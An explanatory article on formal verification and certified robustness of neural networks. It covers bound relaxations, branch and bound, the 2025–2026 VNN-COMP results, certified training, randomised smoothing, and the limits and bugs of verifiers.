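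Several other tools enclose a network's possible values in zonotopes, symmetrical many-sided shapes that also record how different units depend on the same inputs. The two parallel lines in the example correspond to a common way to enclose a ReLU in a zonotope.

At ε = 0.24 the relaxation fails to prove robustness. Both sums now lie between −0.18 and 0.78, the upper line is 0.8125z + 0.14625, and the best bound for any choice of slope is about −0.036. The network is robust there, since the true minimum is 0.02, but a verifier that used only this relaxation would have to return "unknown".

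### DeepMind's dual bounds

Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues at DeepMind (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, reached bounds of a similar kind by a different route. They let the verifier cheat on the connections between layers but charge it a price for doing so. In the example network, let z1 and z2 be the numbers going into the two ReLUs. They ought to equal x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. Suppose instead that each may take any value in its range, and that the quantity to minimise is

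ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) + 0.5 + p1·(x1 + x2 − z1) + p2·(x1 − x2 − z2)

where p1 and p2 are the prices. When z1 and z2 have their proper values, both brackets are zero and the expression is simply the margin. Its minimum with the extra freedom therefore cannot be higher than m*, whatever the prices.

Cutting the connections separates the expression into small problems that a computer can solve independently, one for the inputs and one for each ReLU. At ε = 0.2 with both multipliers at zero, the inputs contribute 0, the first ReLU 0 and the second −0.7. Adding the constant 0.5 gives −0.2, the same as the interval bound. With p1 = 0.875 and p2 = −0.875, the contributions are −0.35, 0 and −0.0875, and the bound rises to 0.0625. No other multipliers give a higher bound for this network, because 0.0625 is the limit of the linear relaxation.

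A gradient method again searches for good Lagrange multipliers, and stopping it at any point still gives a valid bound. Each small problem involves only a single unit or layer, so the approach also works for networks whose units are not ReLUs, whereas Reluplex depends on the ReLU's two linear pieces.

### Branch and bound

The cheap bounds give up too easily and the exact methods examine too many cases. Branch and bound uses the first to cut down the work of the second:

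1. Calculate a lower bound for the whole perturbation set. If it is positive, the property holds.
2. Run an attack. If it finds a counterexample, stop.
3. Otherwise, choose a ReLU that could be either active or inactive and divide the problem into those two cases.
4. Calculate a bound for each case, discard the cases with positive bounds and divide the others again.

The program has proved the property when no cases are left. Even if the bounds never rule out a case, the program eventually fixes every ReLU as active or inactive and can then solve each case exactly, so the method is complete. Its speed depends on how early it can discard cases.

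One split rescues the proof that failed at ε = 0.24. Divide the square according to the sign of x1 − x2. Where it is negative or zero, the second ReLU puts out nothing, and the margin is at least 0.5. Where it is positive, the second ReLU passes on x1 − x2 exactly and needs no upper line. With z as the lower line for the first ReLU,

m ≥ (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) + 0.5 = 2·x2 + 0.5

which is at least 0.02 because x2 is at least −0.24. Both bounds are positive, so the property holds, and 0.02 is also the true minimum.

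A verifier can split the inputs instead. If it splits the same square at x1 = 0.3, both ReLUs are always active in the right half, where the bound is 0.02. In the left half, the narrower ranges improve the relaxation enough to give a bound of 0.005. Splitting the inputs works well for ACAS Xu, which has five. An image has thousands of inputs, and halving the range of one pixel changes very little, so verifiers for image networks usually split on ReLUs.

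| Method on the example network | Lower bound at ε = 0.2 | Lower bound at ε = 0.24 | Proves robustness for ε below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.2 | −0.28 | 0.125 |
| Linear relaxation or dual bounds | 0.0625 | −0.036 | 0.225 |
| Branch and bound, run to the end | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

At ε = 0.25 the margin reaches zero at (0.3, −0.25), so no sound method can go further.

The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, combines most of these techniques. It calculates CROWN bounds for many cases at once on a graphics processor. The β refers to multipliers on the conditions that splitting adds, such as x1 − x2 ≥ 0, which let the bound for each case use those conditions. The tool also adds cutting planes, which are extra linear conditions that remove impossible combinations from the relaxation. For smaller networks, it can pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver, along with the tight limits it has calculated.

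### The verification competition

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses 150, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than fifteen times out of sixteen. For most benchmarks, the questions' time limits may total at most six hours.

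*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest entered by eight teams, one of which withdrew. The regular track had 16 benchmarks, each voted for by at least half the participants, and the extended track had 9. α,β-CROWN won, settling 2,575 questions in the regular track, ahead of NeuralSAT with 2,437. The developers of α,β-CROWN had just added a step that cuts away parts of a case already known to be safe, which more than halved the running time on networks that certify the stability of a control system.

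The next year's competition was larger, with thirteen tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. The organisers presented the results on July 24, 2026. α,β-CROWN won again. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular questions, or 94 percent, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 settled, and PyRAT came third with 2,679. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had produced Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

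Results for the winner vary a good deal from one kind of network to another:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per question | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers for chatbot safety | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Image classifiers, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
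| Image classifier, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic sign classifiers with two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 480 seconds | 36 of 45 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

Verification tools have clearly improved on ACAS Xu since 2017. Three tools settled all 186 questions, each within two minutes, including the property on which Reluplex had timed out and one that had taken it 50 hours. Faster computers account for only part of the difference.

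The overall figure of 94 percent is harder to interpret. Nearly a third of the regular questions concern the tiny sentence classifiers, and without those questions the share falls to 91 percent. The benchmark designers also removed some images. For CIFAR-100, they removed those that plain CROWN could already verify, which makes the remaining ones harder than average. For the vision transformers, they removed images that were easy to verify and images for which a long attack had found a counterexample. The percentages therefore measure progress on chosen problems, not how often a verifier would succeed on a new network.

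A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled every question about it, but there were only 18, and some let only one pixel change. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller, with two or three layers, and their questions let every pixel change by one brightness step. α,β-CROWN settled 62 percent of them. Transformers multiply values that both depend on the input, and these products are harder to bound with straight lines than a ReLU is. ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but under the rules a proof counts unless another tool produces a counterexample. On the traffic sign networks, all 36 settled questions were settled by counterexamples, and no tool proved any property.

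A network's form, as well as what it computes, affects how hard it is to verify. Another benchmark rewrites existing networks so that every output stays the same but more ReLUs can switch between active and inactive. α,β-CROWN still settled all 120 of the benchmark's questions, while PyRAT settled 78 percent.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, gives an idea of what branch and bound contributes because it doesn't use it. It runs projected gradient descent, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops without an answer if none of them settles the question. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85 percent as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27 percent as many. Part of the gap comes from running without a graphics processor. Even so, finding a failure in these networks is often easy, and most of the proofs take much more work than a single relaxation.

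The hardest image questions in 2026 came from networks that developers had trained to be easier to certify. Before the competition, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions about six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, and 2,994 timed out. The timeout rate was 6.6 percent for one CIFAR-10 design at ε = 2/255 and 14.3 percent for a wider version of the same network. Kaulen then built a benchmark of 60 questions from these networks, deliberately including many of the slow and unsolved ones. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60.

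## Building networks that are easier to certify

Developers can make a network easier to certify by training it so that quickly computed bounds are enough for a proof. They can also add random noise to an input many times and use the network's most common prediction, which gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the network's internal structure.

### Robust but unprovable

A network can withstand attacks and still be nearly impossible to verify. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) adversarially trained a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network that kept 73.26 percent accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 2/255, but a branch-and-bound verifier certified only 1.2 percent of the first 500 test images. A second network of the same design, trained for certification, kept 70.71 percent accuracy under attack, and the verifier certified 64.4 percent of the same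 images. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) ran a verifier on the first ten test images for each of five adversarially trained networks, and it certified none of the images within 1,000 seconds.

A network is hard to certify when many of its ReLUs could be either active or inactive within the perturbation set. Neither ordinary nor adversarial training discourages such ReLUs, because in both the loss depends only on the network's outputs at particular inputs.

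In the small example network, one step of adversarial training changed the weights u1 and u2 in the score of B to 0.7 and −0.7. This made the network robust at ε = 0.3, with a lowest margin of 0.08, but interval bounds cannot prove it. They allow the first ReLU to be 0 while the second is 0.63, which gives a lower bound of 0 − 0.63 + 0.5 = −0.13. A linear relaxation is tight enough to prove robustness here, but in a deep network its bounds get looser with each layer.

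### Putting the bound into the loss

An interval bound is computed through additions, multiplications and maximums, so it has a gradient with respect to every weight, just as the margin does. Training can therefore use gradient descent to raise the bound directly.

The example network starts with its original weights, 1 and −1, and its loss is the negative of the interval bound at ε = 0.3. The bound starts at 0 − 0.9 + 0.5 = −0.4. One step of size 1 changes the weights to 0.4 and −0.7 and raises the bound to 0.05, so a single interval calculation now proves that the network is robust.

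The step can also make the network less accurate. At (0.4, −0.4), which is outside the square, the original network and the adversarially trained one both output B. The new network scores B at only 0.44 and A at 0.5, so it outputs A. If B is correct there, the step has introduced an ordinary error, because training shrank useful weights to guard against combinations of values that cannot occur.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, made this work on real image classifiers at DeepMind. Their loss has two parts:

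κ · loss(ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) · loss(worst-case scores)

The worst-case scores combine the lowest possible score for the correct class with the highest possible score for every other class. The loss computed from these scores is never lower than the true worst-case loss, whereas the attack used in adversarial training can only underestimate it. Gowal and colleagues also merged the last layer with the subtraction of one class's score from another's, so that they could bound the difference directly instead of bounding each score separately.

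Training on this loss from the start is unstable, so they began with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training, then slowly lowered κ to 1/2 and raised ε to its target. Their experiments showed that the gradual increase in ε was necessary. Setting the target above the ε used in testing often helped, and their best MNIST network for ε = 0.3 was trained with a target of 0.4.

Training with interval bounds was also fast. For a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training, 8.5 seconds for seven-step adversarial training and two minutes for a competing method with tighter bounds.

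| Data and ε | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Earlier published certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.94% | 97.89% | 97.77% | 96.33% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.34% | 93.88% | 91.95% | 80.68% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 70.16% | 54.91% | 50.02% | 53.89% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 49.49% | 34.77% | 32.04% | 21.78% |

In these 2018 results, certified accuracy on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels was 6.13 percent at ε = 1/255. That is far above the 0.1 percent expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, but accuracy on unaltered pictures was only 15.96 percent, compared with 51.16 percent after ordinary training.

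The certified figures for MNIST and CIFAR-10 come from an exact solver with a time limit. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the solver certified 32.04 percent of images and interval bounds alone would have certified 31.56 percent, so training had made these usually loose bounds nearly tight. Training can adapt a network specifically to one kind of bound. *Cascading Robustness Verification* warns that a verifier using a different bound can then give the network a lower score, even if its true robustness is the same.

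### Why loose bounds train better

Interval bounds have usually trained better networks than tighter relaxations, even though tighter bounds estimate the worst-case loss more accurately. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) explains this by how the bounds change during training.

Gradient descent works well when a small change in the weights produces a small, predictable change in the loss, but CROWN bounds can jump. A common version of CROWN chooses the line that bounds each ReLU from below based on which end of the input range is further from zero. For a range from −0.50 to 0.49, the line is flat and its lowest value is 0. For a range from −0.49 to 0.50, the line has slope 1 and its lowest value is −0.49. A tiny change in a weight can therefore move the bound by almost half a unit. In measurements on an MNIST network, CROWN had more of these jumps than the other relaxations. A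 zonotope method called DeepZ had none, but its bounds became extremely sensitive to small changes very early in training.

Interval bounds are looser but change smoothly, and they tighten as the network adapts during training. Researchers now generally train with interval bounds and verify the finished network with tighter methods, such as α,β-CROWN.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Pure interval training restricts the network more than it needs to. Newer methods combine it with adversarial training, whose loss underestimates the worst-case loss. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses. SABR finds an adversarial example and calculates interval bounds only for a small box around it. Neither method's loss is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but the certificates are still valid because a sound verifier checks the network after training.

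Two methods from 2026 also use an adversarially trained "teacher" network to train a new one. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the new network to reproduce the teacher's internal values just before the last layer. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, trains it to give attacked images the same class probabilities the teacher gives the unaltered versions. The table shows certified accuracy, with accuracy on unaltered images in brackets. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and 64-by-64-pixel images.

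| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, 2018 | 50.0% (70.2%) | 32.0% (49.5%) | |
| MTL-IBP in CTBench, a 2025 benchmark | 64.4% (78.8%) | 35.4% (54.3%) | 27.7% (36.0%) |
| MTL-IBP with new settings, 2026 | 64.5% (79.9%) | 35.3% (54.2%) | 30.7% (39.8%) |
| CC-Dist, 2026 | 64.4% (81.6%) | 35.1% (55.2%) | 27.6% (43.9%) |
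| AD-CERT, 2026 | 65.1% (79.2%) | 35.8% (53.7%) | 28.2% (40.1%) |
| SortNet | 56.9% (67.7%) | 40.4% (54.8%) | 18.2% (25.7%) |

The row with new settings comes from Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos's *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026). They suspected that researchers had compared methods at arbitrary points on the trade-off between ordinary and certified accuracy, so they used the same automated search to tune the training settings of four methods. Older methods improved markedly. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, an interval method from 2020 that also uses CROWN bounds reached 76.3 percent ordinary accuracy and 60.9 percent certified accuracy, up from 67.6 and 57.1 percent in the 2025 benchmark.

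Progress has nearly stopped at ε = 8/255. Plain interval training, properly tuned, certifies 35.35 percent, within half a percentage point of the best ReLU network in the table. Kaulen and colleagues found standard deviations of up to half a point when they repeated training from different random starting points, so the order of the top methods means little. At ε = 2/255, the gain since 2018 is about 15 points.

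All these figures may overestimate the share of new images that could be certified, though each certificate remains valid for its own image. Researchers in this field commonly choose training settings based on test-set results, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same so that they could compare their results with earlier ones. When they chose settings using separate images instead, the CIFAR-10 results were almost always worse.

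Results also depend on the training setup. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist with their own teacher and software, it certified 59.8 percent of CIFAR-10 images at ε = 2/255, compared with the 64.4 percent that De Palma reported. They acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap.

SortNet's lead at ε = 8/255 suggests that the design of ReLU networks may be part of why they are hard to certify. De Palma suspects that they have fundamental limitations at this perturbation size. In SortNet, if no input value changes by more than ε, no score changes by more than ε, so a prediction is certified whenever the top score exceeds every other score by more than 2ε.

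Certified training produces networks whose true robustness is known to within a fairly narrow range. At ε = 8/255, CC-Dist networks average 35.1 percent certified accuracy and 36.4 percent accuracy under AutoAttack. But the best adversarially trained networks are about twice as accurate under the same attacks and much more accurate on ordinary images, so developers who insist on a proof give up a great deal of performance.

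### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids bounding the network at all. It starts with any classifier f and builds a new classifier g that answers by vote:

1. Make many copies of the input x.
2. Add independent random noise to every value in each copy, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
3. Run f on all the copies.
4. Answer with the class that f chose most often.

Lecuyer and colleagues proposed this as a defence with a guarantee in 2018 and called it PixelDP. They derived the guarantee from differential privacy, a mathematical theory that limits how much one person's data can affect a published result. The guarantee was valid but covered a smaller radius than it could have. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) found the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the votes alone.

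Suppose f chooses class A for a noisy copy of x with probability at least p, where p is above one half. Then g answers A for every input whose straight-line distance from x is less than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

As before, Φ⁻¹(p) is the value with a fraction p of the standard bell curve's area to its left. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64.

The proof is based on the worst classifier that fits the known facts. Adding δ to the input x shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. We know that f outputs A on at least a fraction p of the old cloud, but not where those points are. In the worst case, they lie where the new cloud has the least weight relative to the old one. That relative weight depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, so the worst classifier outputs A on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and B on the other.

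This boundary lies a distance σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from x. If the input moves a distance d straight towards it, the probability of A falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ gives the fraction of the bell curve below a point. In the example, a move of 0.3 lowers the probability from 0.9 to about 0.75, so A still wins the vote. At 0.64 it reaches one half. Any other classifier with the same p at x does at least as well, which proves the guarantee. It also shows that nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone, since f might be that worst classifier.

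Ford and colleagues used the same formula to estimate the distance to the nearest error. Here the formula gives a guarantee for any f, but the guarantee applies to the vote g, not to f itself.

### The cost of sampling

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to calculate a lower confidence bound on its probability. For example, if f classifies 90,300 of those 100,000 copies as A, the lower bound is about 0.9. If the bound is one half or lower, the procedure abstains.

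The confidence level leaves at most a 0.1 percent chance that a certificate is wrong because of an unlucky sample, so at most ten false certificates are expected in 10,000. The certifiable radius grows only slowly with the number of samples. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, it cannot exceed about 3.8σ.

Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on a 2019 graphics card. An ordinary prediction needs fewer copies of the picture than certification does. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds and 65 percent of the answers were correct, but the classifier abstained on 12 percent of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1 percent. An attacker may also be able to force an abstention inside the certified radius by choosing an input where the vote is nearly tied.

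The classifier f has to recognise objects through heavy noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on noisy images. More noise allows larger certified radii but hides more of the picture. With a noise level of σ = 0.25, they certified 49 percent of 500 ImageNet pictures at radius 0.5, with 67 percent ordinary accuracy. For radius 3, σ = 1 worked best, with 12 percent certified and 44 percent ordinary accuracy.

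Averaging over the randomness, which has defeated other random defences, doesn't help an attacker here, because the guarantee already concerns the average vote.

### Borrowing a denoiser

The guarantee holds for any f, so f can be a chain of several models. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used an existing diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy, then gave the cleaned picture to an existing standard classifier, without retraining either model. This method certified 71 percent of ImageNet pictures at radius 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous record.

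The table compares several versions, using figures collected in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024). Ordinary accuracy is again in brackets. DRT is a 2022 method that needs specially trained classifiers.

| Method on ImageNet | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP | 16.0% (33.0%) | | | |
| Cohen and colleagues | 49.0% (67.0%) | 37.0% (57.0%) | 29.0% (57.0%) | 19.0% (44.0%) |
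| DRT | 46.8% (52.2%) | 44.4% (49.8%) | 39.8% (49.8%) | 30.4% (49.8%) |
| Diffusion denoiser | 71.1% (82.8%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | 38.1% (77.1%) | 29.5% (60.0%) |

The denoiser's large advantage in certified accuracy at small radii disappears by a radius of 1.5, although the method still classifies many more ordinary pictures correctly. As the noise increases, a denoiser has to fill in more missing detail and may fill in the wrong object. The 2024 work keeps the same general approach but fine-tunes the off-the-shelf models instead of leaving them unchanged.

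### Choosing between the two

| | Certified training and a verifier | Randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Proof | Statistical, usually with at most a 0.1% chance of error per certificate |
| Usual measure of change | Largest change to any value | Straight-line distance |
| Models | Mostly seven-layer networks, images up to 64 by 64 pixels | Any classifier, including large ones on full-size ImageNet pictures |
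| Ordinary accuracy | CIFAR-10: about 80% at ε = 2/255, 54% at 8/255 | ImageNet: 83% at radius 0.5, 60% at radius 2 |
| Certifying one image | Often up to 1,000 seconds | 100,000 runs of the network |
| One prediction | One run | 100 runs or more |

Certified training has a clear advantage for small networks that must answer quickly, since all the extra work happens before deployment. Smoothing is the practical choice for large networks, but each answer requires at least a hundred times as much computation.

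The two measures of change make accuracy figures hard to compare. A radius of 0.64 allows a single pixel value to change by 163 brightness steps. But if all 150,528 values in a full-size ImageNet picture change equally, the same radius allows each to change by less than half a step. In general, the radius must be ε·√n to cover a change of ε to every one of n values.

By this conversion, a radius of 1.5 on ImageNet covers changes of just under one brightness step to every value. Cohen and colleagues certified 29 percent of pictures at that radius in 2019. De Palma's best result at one full step is 14.1 percent, on ImageNet pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. Smoothing therefore seems to do better on large pictures, even by the measure certified training was designed for, although the picture sizes differ and smoothing's guarantee is only statistical. Cohen and colleagues point out that large pictures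 stay recognisable under more noise. Small pictures lack that advantage, and smoothing would need a radius of 1.74 to cover ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

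## What a proof about a neural network covers and what it leaves out

A typical certificate for an image classifier proves that a particular network labels a particular photograph a dog and gives the same label to every image that differs from the photograph by at most 2/255 in each of its 3,072 values. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) reduce such a question to four items: the network, the starting input, its correct class and the perturbation set. The proof still holds if the perturbation set shrinks, but any other change to the four items requires a new proof.

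One earlier certificate for the small example network guarantees that A outscores B whenever x1 is between 0.1 and 0.5 and x2 is between −0.2 and 0.2. It doesn't cover the point (0.3, −0.3), where the network gives the wrong answer. It also no longer applies after another training step, because the weights have changed.

A sound proof that a network has some property gives a much stronger guarantee than any test, because no attack can find an exception while the proof's assumptions hold. But the property may be the wrong one, or the computer that runs the network may not do the arithmetic that the proof assumed. A machine may also act on the network's correct answer in a harmful way. Most networks that companies sell are also far too large for anyone to prove such properties about them.

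### Properties of neighbourhoods and of whole regions

Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so a carmaker cannot prove that its camera network recognises every pedestrian. Proofs about images instead cover only inputs close to pictures that people have labelled. Even a nearby input may not deserve the same label, as with the handwritten digits that permitted changes turned into other digits.

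A proof can be limited to inputs very close to the original. In MetaRoom, a benchmark in the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, tools try to prove that a network still recognises an indoor object after the camera moves, which would be useful for a robot. The movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, and the rotations are on the order of 0.00025 of a degree. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 93 of the 100 properties and refuted six. A developer would need about 50,000 such proofs for each object to cover one metre of camera travel along a single line.

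Text is harder still, because a word can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can. The competition's sentence-classifier benchmark uses variants of each sentence, some with altered characters or words and some rephrased by a language model. A separate network, Sentence-BERT, represents the variants numerically, and the benchmark takes the smallest box in a 30-dimensional space that contains them all. The property to be proved is that the classifier gives the same class at every point in the box. α,β-CROWN proved 418 of these properties and refuted 662.

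A proof does not cover every way of wording the same request, because a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box. The box also contains points that correspond to no sentence, so a counterexample may not be something a user could type. The tools do not verify Sentence-BERT, which is much larger than the classifier.

Some properties can be stated without labelled examples. The inputs of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks are distances, angles and speeds, so a few inequalities can describe every encounter in which the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Other properties compare two runs of the same network. For example, a bank might require that a higher income never lowers an applicant's credit score if everything else is unchanged, and it can state this without knowing any applicant's correct score. The format for verification questions could not express such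 comparisons until a new version came into use in 2026, and the competition then included 50 questions on whether collision-avoidance networks are monotonic in this sense.

Researchers can also use an image generator in place of the missing formula. In another of the competition's benchmarks, one network generates camera images of a vehicle at a stated distance and a second network examines them. The verifier treats the pair as a single network whose five inputs are the distance and a few random values that control the surroundings. α,β-CROWN proved eight of the 21 properties and refuted 12. Each proof covers every image the generator can produce from the permitted values, but it does not establish whether those images resemble what a real camera records.

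These replies work for systems that have a few meaningful inputs or a trustworthy simulator. They don't help the carmaker much, because it still has no mathematical description of a pedestrian.

### Rounding errors

The proofs in earlier sections use real numbers, which can have unlimited digits. Computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds off the rest. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 is 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 is 1. Different processors may add the same numbers in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different scores on different machines.

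A network with a tiny positive margin in exact arithmetic may still give a wrong answer in use because of numerical error. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) cites Jia and Rinard (2020), who showed that people can exploit this error to refute robustness claims.

Rounding also makes competitions harder to judge. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could be correct under the rules. In 2026 the organisers required the input to lie exactly within the limits. If the network's output then missed the failure condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received points, but its answer did not count against tools that had reported a proof.

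Verification tools seem to have contradicted each other on at least one question. On 50 questions about an adaptive cruise controller, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 counterexamples, all without a penalty. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one question must have counted as both proved and refuted.

A verifier can account for rounding by lowering each lower bound and raising each upper bound by the largest possible error. PyRAT's developers describe it as sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU. Most verification methods assume exact real-number arithmetic, so for most certificates we don't know whether the guarantee still holds with rounding, though this matters in practice only where the margin is very small.

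### Bugs in the verifiers

Programming mistakes in a verification tool are hard to notice when they produce a false proof. A false counterexample is easy to expose, but when one tool reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, there is normally no way to tell whether the proof is right.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, got round this by planting the answers. They built small networks as follows:

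1. Generate random inputs with random labels. For half of them, pick a point near the edge of the perturbation set and a wrong class for that point.
2. Train the network to give the wrong class at the chosen point, but aim for a lead of only 0.01, because a larger lead makes the point easier for an attack to find.
3. At the same time, use adversarial training to make the network correct everywhere else. New attacks tended to undo the effect of earlier ones, so keep the attacks from the last 300 rounds and train on all of them.
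4. Attack the finished network with AutoAttack and with projected gradient descent, using 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps. Discard any planted point for which the attacks find a counterexample nearby.

This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. The inputs without a planted point are there to keep developers from answering "not robust" every time.

Four of the networks use average pooling, a layer that replaces each small block of values with its average. α,β-CROWN and another leading tool, NeuralSAT, reported false proofs for two of these four. When they split the problem on the network's units, each tool missed all ten counterexamples hidden in those two networks. Both tools calculate their bounds with the same software library, which treated neighbouring blocks as if they never overlapped. The library's developers fixed the fault after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test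 cases. Agreement between two tools is therefore weaker evidence than it seems if they share code.

The 2023 version of Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, did worse. It reported false proofs for all ten hidden counterexamples in a network with a different activation function, and for 19 of 20 in small vision transformers. Its developers suspect a problem in how it works with the commercial solver Gurobi, but nobody has found the exact cause. The same version had reported proofs for every question in that year's vision transformer benchmark, and those proofs later turned out to be unsound. ACT's success on every transformer question in 2026 therefore deserves some suspicion, although no other tool produced a counterexample.

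The 2026 competition included a version of the planted test with 60 questions. Vibecheck settled 53 without an error, α,β-CROWN settled 59 and got one wrong, and NeuralSAT settled 27 and got eight wrong. Across the whole regular track, the organisers counted 94 errors for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. The count does not separate false proofs from counterexamples that failed the check. Agate, an early prototype, had 955 errors, and its developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples.

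Troxell and colleagues planted the opposite answer. Their networks are robust by construction, so any tool that reports a counterexample is wrong. One construction uses pairs of units whose difference is

ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c), with b larger than c

This difference can never be negative, because ReLU never falls as its input rises. But if s lies between −1 and 1, b is 0.1 and c is 0, interval bounds give a lower bound of −1, because they treat the two units separately and allow the first to be 0 while the second is 1. The verifier therefore needs more computation to prove that the difference is never negative, although a person can see this immediately.

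Another construction maps the whole perturbation set to a single point in the first layers, so the rest of the network, however large, gives the same output for every perturbation in the set. In a third, the researchers use a mixed-integer solver to calculate the exact size of the smallest harmful change, then set ε just below it.

They ran five verifiers on 225 such questions. α,β-CROWN proved 193, NeuralSAT 188, PyRAT 160, Marabou 122 and nnenum 105, though the last three could not read some of the designs. Several tools also reported counterexamples that cannot exist. Most of these errors came from numerical tolerance, for instance when ε was 99.9 percent of the exact limit. More seriously, in a separate test on networks known not to be robust, one popular verifier reported false proofs because it mishandled properties that contain an "or". Its developers have since fixed the fault.

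The planted labels could also be wrong for the 22 networks built from polynomials. The experiment checked that these networks were robust by searching for a failure from 50 random starting points. That test is thorough, but it doesn't prove that no failure exists.

These are all ordinary bugs, and the developers fixed most of them once they had a test case. For most of Zhou and colleagues' 26 networks, no tool reported a false proof, so the bugs don't show that verifiers are usually wrong. But a certificate's reliability depends on the program that produced it, and verifiers are large programs that change quickly.

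### Checking the proof as well as the network

One remedy is for the verifier to output a proof of its result that a smaller, simpler program can check. Some verifiers already do this, and the competition's organisers hope to require it eventually.

Even a checked proof may be about a different network from the one in use. Developers usually train a network in one program, export it to a standard file format and give the file to the verifier, while the product runs yet another version. George and colleagues list ways in which these versions can differ, such as using different rules for filling in the edges of an image. If the verified version uses a different rule from the product, the proof is still valid for that version but does not cover the network in the product.

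TorchLean defines networks inside Lean, a language for writing both programs and mathematical proofs. A small core program checks every step of a proof, so users need to trust only that core and not the far larger software that found the proof. A developer writes the network once, in a style close to that of the PyTorch library, and TorchLean uses that definition to run the network, train it and check bounds on its outputs. The same definition can use exact real numbers or 32-bit floating-point numbers, so a proof can address the difference between them. Outside tools from the CROWN family may still do the hard search, but Lean checks the certificates they return.

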